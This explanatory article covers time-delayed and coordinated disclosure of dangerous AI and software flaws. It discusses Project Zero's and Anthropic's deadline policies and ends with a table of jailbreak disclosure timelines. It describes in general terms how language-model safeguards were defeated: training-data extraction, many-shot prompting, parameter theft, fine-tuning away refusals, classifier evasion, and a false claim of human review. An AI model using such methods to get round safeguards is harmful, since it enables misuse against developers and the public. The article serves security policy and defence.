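# Time-delayed release of details about dangerous AI capabilities

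## What is withheld, and the argument for publishing it later

Time-delayed release means withholding the details of a dangerous finding about an AI system for a limited period, then publishing them. In a typical case, a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. She tells only the developer, the developer changes the system, and some weeks later she publishes the method in a paper. The practice comes from computer security, where people who find flaws in software have argued for decades about whom to tell and when.

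The researcher reports that a dangerous result exists but withholds the details that would let a reader reproduce it. In software, the dangerous result is usually a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use), and the most sensitive detail is an exploit (a working means of using that flaw). The nearest equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, an input or method that makes the model give help its developer meant it to refuse.

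What a delay can achieve depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can change its safeguards after release. Anyone can download, alter and run the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training), so nobody can recall it after release.

An embargo is a period in which the finder shares a detail only with those who can act on it. Coordinated disclosure means telling the responsible developer first and publishing later, by agreement or after a deadline. At the deadline, which in software is often 90 days after the report, the detail comes out whether or not a fix exists. A finder can also set a release condition, an event that must happen before publication, such as a working fix.

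Delayed release is easy to confuse with permanent redaction, restricted access and slow publication. Permanent redaction removes a detail with no plan to restore it, as when a biologist leaves a genetic sequence out of a paper for good. Restricted access limits who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but does not determine what anyone publishes about it. Slow publication, such as eight months in peer review, also means that attackers see a paper late, but nobody chose the delay for safety or used it to warn the developer.

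OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text generator, is a borderline case because the company withheld the model itself. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that in February 2019 OpenAI declined to share the trained weights of the larger versions immediately, because it feared people would mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI instead released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The weights are the most complete detail a developer can withhold, since anyone who has them doesn't need to reproduce the model.

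### Four levels of detail

Someone who discovers a dangerous capability can usually disclose part of what they know and withhold the rest. Suppose a student discovers how to get two lemonades for the price of one from a drinks machine. She can describe her finding at four levels of detail and set a separate release date for each.

| Level | What the student publishes | When she might publish it |
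|---|---|---|
| That it exists | "Some drinks machines give away free lemonade." | At once |
| What it affects | "The fault is in the Fizzomat 3, in machines built before May." | When the maker has warned the owners |
| The general method | "The machine loses count if a customer changes an order halfway." | When most owners have installed the repair |
| A working copy | The exact buttons, in order, with the timing | A year later, or never |

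The make and model are most useful to the owners, who can unplug the machine, while the exact buttons are most useful to a student who wants a drink but won't experiment to find them. Shevlane and Dafoe find that different parts of AI research also help different people. Code helps people of lower ability most, because skilled people could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who cannot pay for the training, and a strong scientific insight helps capable people who would not quite have reached it alone. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake news generator built to study the threat, released its parts at different times. They published the code with the research, sent the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later.

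Even the least detailed disclosure carries some risk. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". It distinguishes data hazards, where the danger comes from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for someone well prepared to work out the rest. Proof that something is possible can help a rival by showing that the effort is worthwhile. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out a promising way of doing harm saves an adversary from searching through a huge number of possibilities, even if the facts are already in print.

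A finder who announces a result but withholds the method has already told attackers where to look. Bostrom warns that visible concealment can make things worse, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable and invest more in finding it. An embargo that outsiders don't know about avoids this problem but leaves users unwarned.

### How security research came to delay

Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century over whether to discuss weak locks in public, and people in software later had the same argument about security flaws. When a flaw stayed private, customers could not ask for a repair and the vendor had little reason to pay for one. In November 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, the US military's research agency DARPA had a coordination centre set up in Pittsburgh, now known as CERT/CC, to pass reports between finders and vendors.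 Some researchers were dissatisfied with this arrangement, and in 1993 Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq, with a policy of publishing flaws whatever the vendor did about them. This practice, known as full disclosure, put pressure on vendors and informed users, but attackers learned of the flaws on the same day. Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked it in 2001 as "information anarchy", and the compromise that followed was called "responsible disclosure", though Microsoft and CERT/CC later preferred the word "coordinated". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a version in which the finder and vendor negotiate a timetable, sometimes through a third party, and publish jointly on the agreed day. They typically leave out the proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw works, to slow down anyone building an exploit.

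Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can fix the product, but with AI there may be no such vendor. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives an example from the centre's own files. Attackers can craft inputs that fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a neural network to data. Notifying the inventors of gradient descent would not fix the flaw, and outsiders often cannot tell which products contain such a classifier.

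### The argument for delay

The case for withholding a detail and then publishing it rests on four premises. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. *The detail would add to what attackers can do.* If they already have it, or could do nothing with it, withholding it protects nobody.
2. *It will stay unknown to them during the delay.* A leak would end the secrecy, and so would rediscovery, which is someone else finding the same flaw or method independently. Defenders might notice neither.
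3. *Someone will use the time to reduce the harm.* A delay can give defenders a head start, a period in which they have the detail and attackers do not. If they spend it doing nothing, the same harm arrives later.
4. *Publication afterwards does more good than harm.* Other developers can look for the same weakness and other researchers can check the claim. Where those gains will never outweigh the danger, the finder should redact the detail permanently.

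### Would the detail help attackers?

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire examined when disclosure helps security, starting from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the cryptographers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, has two variables: how much a disclosure helps attackers, by tipping them off to something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them. If it helps defenders a lot and attackers hardly at all, openness is better, and Swire calls this the open source paradigm. In the military paradigm, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all, so secrecy is better. If it helps neither group much, the information is in effect already in the public domain.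 If it helps both a lot, Swire speaks of information sharing, and an embargo suits this case because the finder wants to reach defenders without reaching attackers.

Swire also explained why secrecy is often ineffective in computing. A hidden trap works best against someone who has never met it. An army may get one attempt at a defended position, but a hacker can easily test a firewall or a mass-market program many times and learn from every failure. Public chatbots are much the same, since anyone with an account can keep trying prompts. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy should do little to keep others from finding a jailbreak that patient amateurs could stumble on, and more when the result took rare skill or private access to the model.

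Supporters of immediate publication often go further and say that attackers already know the details being withheld. Swire compared this belief to the strong form of the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices reflect all existing information, public or private. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security writer Shostack (2004) thought supporters need to claim only that attackers know enough to work with. He described public, restricted and underground markets in such information, and said it is hard to know how good the underground one is. Swire replied that if attackers need only enough information to work with, their situation is closer to an efficient market, and there is less reason for secrecy. Both agreed that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack worried that defenders would guess too low and assume that attackers would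 need weeks to make a discovery.

The best answer to the objection is that attackers differ. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge an attacker would have gained without the publication, either by discovering it or by learning it from other attackers. The most capable attackers would often have the knowledge anyway, and the least capable could not use it. Publication therefore matters most to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. The zone's width depends on what is published. A ready-made exploit extends it downwards to people with almost no expertise, and an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it upwards to nearly everyone else. On this view, someone who objects that a well-funded state already knows the details has chosen the attacker whom publication affects least.

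A replication of GPT-2 tests this reasoning. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same and that holding back the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected that OpenAI's delay was too long. It lasted several months, while software researchers often wait about one. The students did show that withholding the weights does little to stop competent people who already have the method. They showed much less about people who lack the skill or computing power to repeat the work, and their own release gave those people a working model. Shevlane and Dafoe add that rebuilding a model from a paper is far easier than coming up with the idea. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, arguing that a researcher should ask what decision she would want the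 whole field to make.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software vulnerabilities revealed through full disclosure with attacks on those revealed through limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack after the report, made attacks spread faster and carried them to a larger share of the possible targets. The effect was greater in periods with many newly reported flaws, when defenders had more to deal with. These results are evidence against the idea that attackers already knew everything. Full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but it made them come earlier in the life of the flaw. On this evidence, withholding a detail delays attacks, which is useful mainly if users are installing a repair in the meantime.

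Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the case for disclosing software flaws carries over to AI. Vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and can install itself over the internet. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers would probably have found many of them anyway. Misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

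Shevlane and Dafoe's examples were text and speech generators, and a jailbreak doesn't fit the contrast neatly. On a hosted model, it looks like a flaw in a website, because one company can change the system for every user at once. Shevlane and Dafoe count that kind of central control in favour of disclosure. No company can change every copy of an open-weight model, so the same published details are more useful to an attacker, who can keep using them on a saved copy.

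That value also changes as attackers' tools improve. Melissa Hathaway writes that frontier models can now find exploitable flaws in software on their own, at unprecedented speed and scale (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). For the kinds of flaw these models find easily, publishing the details helps an attacker who has such a model less than it once did, though it helps an attacker without one as much as before.

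## What ends the delay: dates, fixes and other conditions

Anyone who withholds a detail has to decide what will end the delay, preferably before making the report, since the vendor will want to know how long it has. The table below shows the six possible endings for the student from the drinks-machine example, who knows the exact buttons for a free lemonade and is waiting to publish them.

| Ending | What the student waits for | Who can stall it | How it can fail |
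|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The first of June | Only the student | June arrives and the machines still give away lemonade. |
| A fix made | The maker has a repair ready | The maker | The maker never gets round to it. |
| A fix installed | The owners have fitted the repair | Every owner | One machine in a bus station never gets the repair. |
| A safeguard tested | A friend has tried the repaired machine and had to pay full price | The maker, by refusing to lend a machine, or the friend | The friend tries the old buttons but not a small variation. |
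| The affected model retired | The last Fizzomat 3 has gone for scrap | The maker and the owners | Somebody keeps one in a garage. |
| Publication by someone else | Nothing, because another student posts the buttons | Nobody | The owners get no warning. |

A set date is the only planned end to a delay that the vendor cannot postpone, though the finder can. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, according to its policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). The longest of those waits was 216 days, for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

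If disclosure waits for a fix, the vendor controls the date, and a slow repair lengthens the embargo. OpenAI asks people who report flaws in its systems to keep the details private until it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation" in place, and only then agrees a timeline with them. The two sides may also disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed that a single flaw had been fixed. This is hardest to judge when the code runs on the vendor's own servers, where outsiders can't inspect it, or when the vendor has temporarily switched off the faulty part.

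A fix protects people only once they install it. When a flaw is in a shared component, the component's developers may have to repair it, then each company that builds the component into a product has to update that product, and then each user has to install the update. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* quotes Tim Willis of Project Zero telling users that a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update and install it". The time between a fix becoming available and users installing it is called the patch gap. Finders can't tell when every user has installed an update, so they usually wait a set number of days after the fix, such as 30 or 45, before releasing details. Hosted models have almost no patch gap.

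Testing a fix matters because first attempts are often poor. Project Zero has several times found that a vendor's initial patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw. A language model developer who has every prompt that defeated a safeguard could block only those prompts and leave the underlying weakness in place. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that lets its evaluators withhold some of the exact prompts so that they can check whether the developer has really fixed the problem.

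The delay in publishing a jailbreak that works on one hosted model can reasonably end when the developer retires that model, since the prompts are then of little use. However, the next model may share the weakness. An open-weight model can never be fully retired, because people can keep running their copies.

Any of these plans can be cut short if someone else publishes the details first. *Daily Drop (1296)*, a newsletter by bragg, reports that in May 2026 exploit code for a Linux flaw leaked before the distributions (the organisations that package Linux for users) could ship patches. A vendor can also end the secrecy by accident. When an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code, and Project Zero regards publishing the fix as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw.

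### Project Zero's changing deadline

On its security blog, Google (2010) proposed a 60-day deadline for critical flaws and expected the pressure on vendors to leave attackers "smaller windows of opportunity". Google's Project Zero later settled on 90 days and kept to it even when the vendor was Microsoft. It reported two Windows flaws on 17 October 2014 and published them 90 days later, on 15 January 2015, as eWeek's *Google Project Zero Continues Its Microsoft Zero-Day Assault* (2015) recounts.

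Before 2020, 90 days was a maximum, and Project Zero could publish a vulnerability's details sooner if the vendor fixed it sooner. In 2020 it began waiting until day 90 even if the vendor had finished on day 20, an example Project Zero gave in Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The change was meant to encourage vendors to release patches early so that users had time to install them. Willis said Project Zero dropped the rule because vendors did not noticeably speed up and still worried that details would come out before most users had the patch, as The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* reported.

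The replacement, in force from 2021, was known as 90+30. The vendor had 90 days to produce a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Otherwise, Project Zero published them on day 90. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives two examples: a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 meant publication on day 113. A vendor that was nearly ready on day 90 could ask for up to 14 more days. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, adopted much the same rule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

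From July 2025, Project Zero also announced each report within about a week of making it. Willis (2025) said these notices would give the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Of the four levels of detail, Project Zero published the existence of a flaw and the product it affected almost at once, and kept the method and the working copy for later.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X began at 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

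Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change, all related to large language models. First, attackers who use the models find and exploit flaws faster, and two parties are more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which Silvanovich calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, the 30-day wait after a patch gave users a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate over each one, whereas a disclosure date that depends only on the report can be handled automatically.

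Few exceptions remain. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has already published the details, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. It also expects to keep granting rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. The team will still record whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this won't change the publication date.

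### Other rules now in use

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search other people's software, especially open-source software, for flaws. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, it shortened its own deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day deadline for all flaws with 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Once a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

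Anthropic's reasons resemble Project Zero's. Its old policy rested on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and the company no longer believes either. But it kept a wait after the patch, which Project Zero had just abandoned as pointless. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the original 45-day wait as time for users to install the fix before details of how to exploit the flaw became public. Anthropic and Project Zero seem to disagree about how many attackers can work backwards from a patch, since the wait protects users only from attackers who can't.

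Anthropic's deadlines are also more negotiable. It can grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source program) who is making progress. It will agree a separate timetable for software that is slow to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, or for a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard. The deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

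Transluce's rules treat security flaws in AI systems differently from behavioural ones. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in doing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Only the most severe weaknesses in safeguards qualify, such as a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, or later by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort.

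Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before it publishes behavioural flaws, such as flattery of users, deception and bad responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether staying silent about the flaw would help the public. Knowing that a chatbot flatters people may help customers choose a better one, and is of little use to a criminal.

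An unfixable jailbreak doesn't fit well into either category. It may be as dangerous as any security flaw, but it doesn't meet Transluce's requirement that a feasible fix exist, so the 60-day limit doesn't clearly apply. In such cases, Transluce relies on an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, which lets it withhold dangerous specifics from the public, particularly for open-weight models. It has set no date for releasing them.

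Other evaluators need not copy these rules. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing, requires evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. A policy could presumably meet that requirement whether its deadline was 30 days or 120.

The organisations that distribute Linux have the shortest limit. They share advance warning of flaws on a private mailing list, where embargoes can last at most 14 days (Dahlman, 2026, *Re*, a message to a public list on open-source security). The 14 days start when someone reports the flaw to the private list, and the finder may have told the program's authors long before.

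Some policies have no deadline. OpenAI leaves timelines "open-ended by default" for flaws it finds in other people's software, reasoning that its models will find more complex flaws that take longer to fix properly. It reserves the right to publish where it sees a public interest. For Google's reward programme, which covers flaws that outsiders find in its own products, *Expanding Transparency* promises automatic publication of reports that earned at least $10,000 and arrived on or after 1 December 2026, provided at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Google does not automatically publish reports of unfixed flaws, but it lets researchers publish their own findings if they give reasonable notice. Google's Project Zero works to a fixed date instead.

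### One flaw under each rule

Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw on day 0, and the vendor either releases a fix on day 20 or never releases one. The table shows when the technical details come out in each case, assuming nobody leaks them, uses them in an attack or agrees to an extension.

| Rule | Fix on day 20 | No fix, ever |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
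| Silvanovich's Full 90, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Full 30, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 65 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027, high or critical severity | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027, other severities | Day 50 | Day 45 |
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | By day 60 | By day 60 |
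| Linux distributions' list, if the researcher writes to it on day 0 | By day 14 | By day 14 |
| Google's reward programme | Day 50 at the earliest | No automatic publication |
| OpenAI, flaws in others' software | No set date | Possibly never |

Anthropic's entries in the table depend on how one reads its policy. Anthropic promises in one clause to publish details after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", and in another to wait after the patch before publishing full technical details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity called these statements contradictory. They are consistent if Anthropic announces the flaw with some details when the patch appears and publishes the rest later, and the table uses that reading. If there is no patch, the policy sets only the deadline.

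In the Linux entry, the flaw becomes public six days before its fix. A researcher can avoid this by working with the program's developers first and writing to the distributions when the fix is nearly ready. If she writes on day 20, the embargo ends by day 34. A 14-day limit suits packaging a fix but would be very short for developing one.

Waiting for a fix leads to earlier publication than a deadline does only if the fix comes soon enough. Let *D* be the deadline, *F* the day of the fix and *w* the wait afterwards. Under a purely fix-based rule, the details come out on day *F* + *w*, which is before the deadline only if *F* is less than *D* − *w*. With a 90-day deadline and a 30-day wait, the fix must therefore come before day 60. A fix on day 20 brings the details out on day 50, a fix on day 200 brings them out on day 230, and if the vendor never fixes the problem, they stay private for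 good. If the deadline is also 30 days, a fix-based rule with a 30-day wait can never lead to earlier publication.

Under 90+30, users had 30 days to install any fix that arrived by day 90. Under Full X they have *X* − *F* days, so a fix on day 20 leaves them 70 days at first, 40 from February 2027 and only 10 from January 2028. The first stage of Project Zero's new policy therefore gives users more time than the old one if the vendor works quickly, but less if it works slowly. A fix on day 83 used to leave them 30 days and now leaves them 7.

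Anthropic's new rule rewards the vendor for any fix. If a vendor patches a critical flaw on day 29, Anthropic withholds the full details until day 59, but if the vendor misses the deadline, Anthropic can publish them on day 30.

### Whether deadlines make vendors act

Project Zero bases its case for deadlines on its researchers' experience without them. For more than a decade, they had let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took over six months while some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced deadlines, vendors fixed most flaws in time. By 29 July 2025, it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

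This record comes from a team judging its own policy, with no comparison group. Vendors may have been getting faster anyway, as automatic updates spread and companies hired more security staff. They may also have handled some of Project Zero's reports faster by delaying other people's. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline. It hopes the problem will shrink as more researchers set deadlines, but if every report is urgent, a vendor must still choose which to fix first.

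The failed 2020 trial is a reason to doubt the new policy, because it had the same publication dates as Full 90. Vendors had a reason to fix flaws early, since an early fix gave users longer to install it, but Project Zero saw no significant change in how long they took. If Full X speeds vendors up, it will probably be because of deadlines shorter than 90 days.

Microsoft made the best-known objection in 2016, when Google published a Windows flaw and Microsoft said the disclosure "could put customers at potential risk", as Fortune (2016) reported. Google's Project Zero answered that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several flaws, and the team typically publishes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a different flaw to start with. The fix also tends to arrive soon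 after a missed deadline, which leaves attackers little time to use the published flaw.

That answer is weaker now, for reasons Silvanovich gives herself. If language models have made exploiting a flaw much faster, turning a published report into an attack no longer takes the effort that used to protect users. The earlier comparison of full and limited disclosure also counts against that answer, although that study did not look at deadlines of this kind.

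More flaws may also become public before they are fixed. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period, while 60 became public without a patch. Full 90 has no grace period, so if vendors had worked at the same pace under it, 298 flaws (about 15%) would have become public before they were fixed, instead of 60 (3%). Vendors would no doubt have fixed some of those 238 sooner had they known they couldn't get an extension. These figures are for a 90-day deadline, however, and the deadline will be 30 days.

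Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports before it chose the dates. They worried most that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their methods. They also warned that they might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by making the reduction to 30 days gradual. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term value, though that value is falling.

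### The burden on maintainers

A large company can hire people to meet a deadline, but much of the software that companies depend on comes from volunteers who have other jobs. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who predicted that under Project Zero's policy "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, and that the other took 31.

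Her figures are good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for Project Zero's reports, but those reports are unusually good. The team holds itself to high standards of clarity and reproducibility, often suggests a fix, and accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently. The figures also don't measure what the volunteers put aside to meet the deadline.

The load looks heavier by other measures. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (about 12%). The true share is probably higher, because some of the reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, most of these flaws would go unpatched for a long time at the pace so far. Anthropic had also let some of its own deadlines pass without publishing. Across the industry, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000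 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who runs coordinated disclosure there, thought security teams were "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'".

Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' work. It sends a proposed patch or other protection where it can, agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports, and offers some of them free use of its models. It also plans to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. A proposed patch saves maintainers some writing, but they still have to check that it works and doesn't break anything else.

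In April 2026 maintainers debated on the open-source security list whether embargoes were still worthwhile. Jeremy Stanley described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. Dahlman replied that it depended on how the flaw was found. He said a flaw that a small, free model can find on a home computer is unlikely to stay secret, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find might. He also thought that giving up embargoes would increase the workload, because publication makes a flaw urgent and maintainers would have to drop other work each time a new one appeared.

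Dahlman's question suggests a deadline that depends on how hard the flaw was to find. None of the policies here sets one, perhaps because finders would have to guess how hard the flaw would be for a stranger with different tools to find, and finding flaws is quickly getting easier.

### Whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, while Anthropic gives the more serious ones 15 days less, a difference Infosecurity Magazine noted in its report on Anthropic's change. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed for a while, but the deadline is meant to reflect what attackers can find, which includes minor flaws.

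The argument is weaker than it first looks. Users care about expected damage, which is the chance that attackers find a flaw multiplied by the harm it would do. If two flaws are equally easy to find and one would do ten times the harm, each extra day of leaving that one unfixed adds ten times the expected damage, so a maintainer with one free evening should fix it first. Severity probably also affects discovery, since attackers presumably search hardest for the flaws that are worth most to them.

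If a maintainer misses a shorter deadline for severe flaws, the most dangerous details are the first to come out. Anthropic's rule therefore works well only when the deadline pushes maintainers to fix flaws in time, and its provision for software that is slow to update covers only some of the cases where they don't.

Someone also has to decide how severe each flaw is. Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer, who can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium. Garrity notes that Anthropic has acknowledged the opposite problem in its own ratings, with Claude judging flaws to be more severe than outside experts did when they checked by hand. Arguments over severity take time, which Project Zero wanted to save by fixing a single date. Project Zero also loses less by ignoring severity, because it tries to report only serious flaws.

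## Jailbreaks published after a fix

A software vendor usually fixes a flaw by changing the faulty lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, so there are no such lines to change. When a researcher agrees with a developer to publish a jailbreak "after the fix", the two may therefore mean different things by "fix". The table shows four kinds of fix for a hosted model, each with the equivalent repair to the drinks machine that gives away free lemonade.

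| Fix | What the developer does | The same repair to the drinks machine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known input | Refuses requests that match the reported one | Makes it ignore one exact sequence of buttons | Other sequences that confuse it in the same way |
| Screen a family of inputs | Trains a classifier, a second model that checks requests and answers, on many variations | Posts a guard who has watched fifty cheats at work | Tricks the guard hasn't seen, and honest customers he turns away |
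| Retrain the model | Adjusts the model so that it refuses more reliably | Improves how the machine counts | Orders long or strange enough to make it miscount anyway |
| Retire the model | Stops running it | Scraps every Fizzomat 3 | The Fizzomat 4, if it counts the same way |

Blocking an input is quick, but the block is easy to get round. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that an odd request made ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including personal details (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). When the paper came out, a 404 Media reporter tried the request and ChatGPT refused it (*Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). The team's summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, had warned that this kind of block patches the exploit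 but doesn't fix the vulnerability. The model had still memorised its training data, and other requests might extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

Anthropic compared two of the other fixes on a jailbreak that relies on very long inputs. Retraining the model only delayed the harmful answers, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*, while checking and altering each request before it reached the model cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries on average instead of about two, which would be tedious by hand but easy to automate. The real protection may be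 better, since a question that fails once may keep failing, and a developer can ban an account after dozens of failed attempts.

A developer can also redesign its whole safeguard system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both approaches. Anthropic patched a weakness that let government testers get past its classifiers with a false claim of human review. After the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying type of flaw.

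Stricter screening can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that after someone reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The company deliberately blocks some harmless requests too, as what it calls a "safety margin". A developer could stop every jailbreak by refusing every question, so a developer who claims that a fix works should also report how many honest users it turns away.

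### Six cases and their timelines

Three of the cases below date from before 2025. The first is the training-data attack, and the second is Anthropic's work on very long inputs, published as *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The third is an attack that recovered part of a commercial model's parameters through ordinary paid access, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). This attack is theft rather than a jailbreak, but the researchers handled it in the same way.

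The newer cases are all jailbreaks. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) showed that customers could undo a model's refusals by training it further on harmless-looking data. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which announced an automated method of defeating classifiers, and a technical paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Two months later *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reported a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that uses patterns of examples.

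The entries come from the finders' own disclosure statements. A dash means that the statement gives no answer.

| Published | Whom the finders told | How long they waited | Fixed by then | Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 (history), Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI, and the makers of the open models in the study | 90 days from 30 August | OpenAI had blocked the request | The method and 100 long extracts | – |
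| March 2024 (history), Carlini and colleagues | Every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others | – | OpenAI and Google had made the attack harder | The method, and results for two older models | The stolen parameters, which the team deleted |
| 2 April 2024 (history), Anthropic | Other AI developers | – | Anthropic had protected its own systems | The method | – |
| February 2025, *No, of Course I Can!* | OpenAI on 17 January, and Anthropic | OpenAI paid a reward after 35 days | –, though both companies allowed publication | A new attack, and defences against older ones | – |
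| 17 February 2026, UK AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | At least six weeks | Both had some measures in place and were working on more | The general method | Some details of the algorithm, the attack text and the code |
| April 2026, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | OpenAI | – | – | The method, and which models resisted it | Harmful parts of the prompts, and most of the answers |

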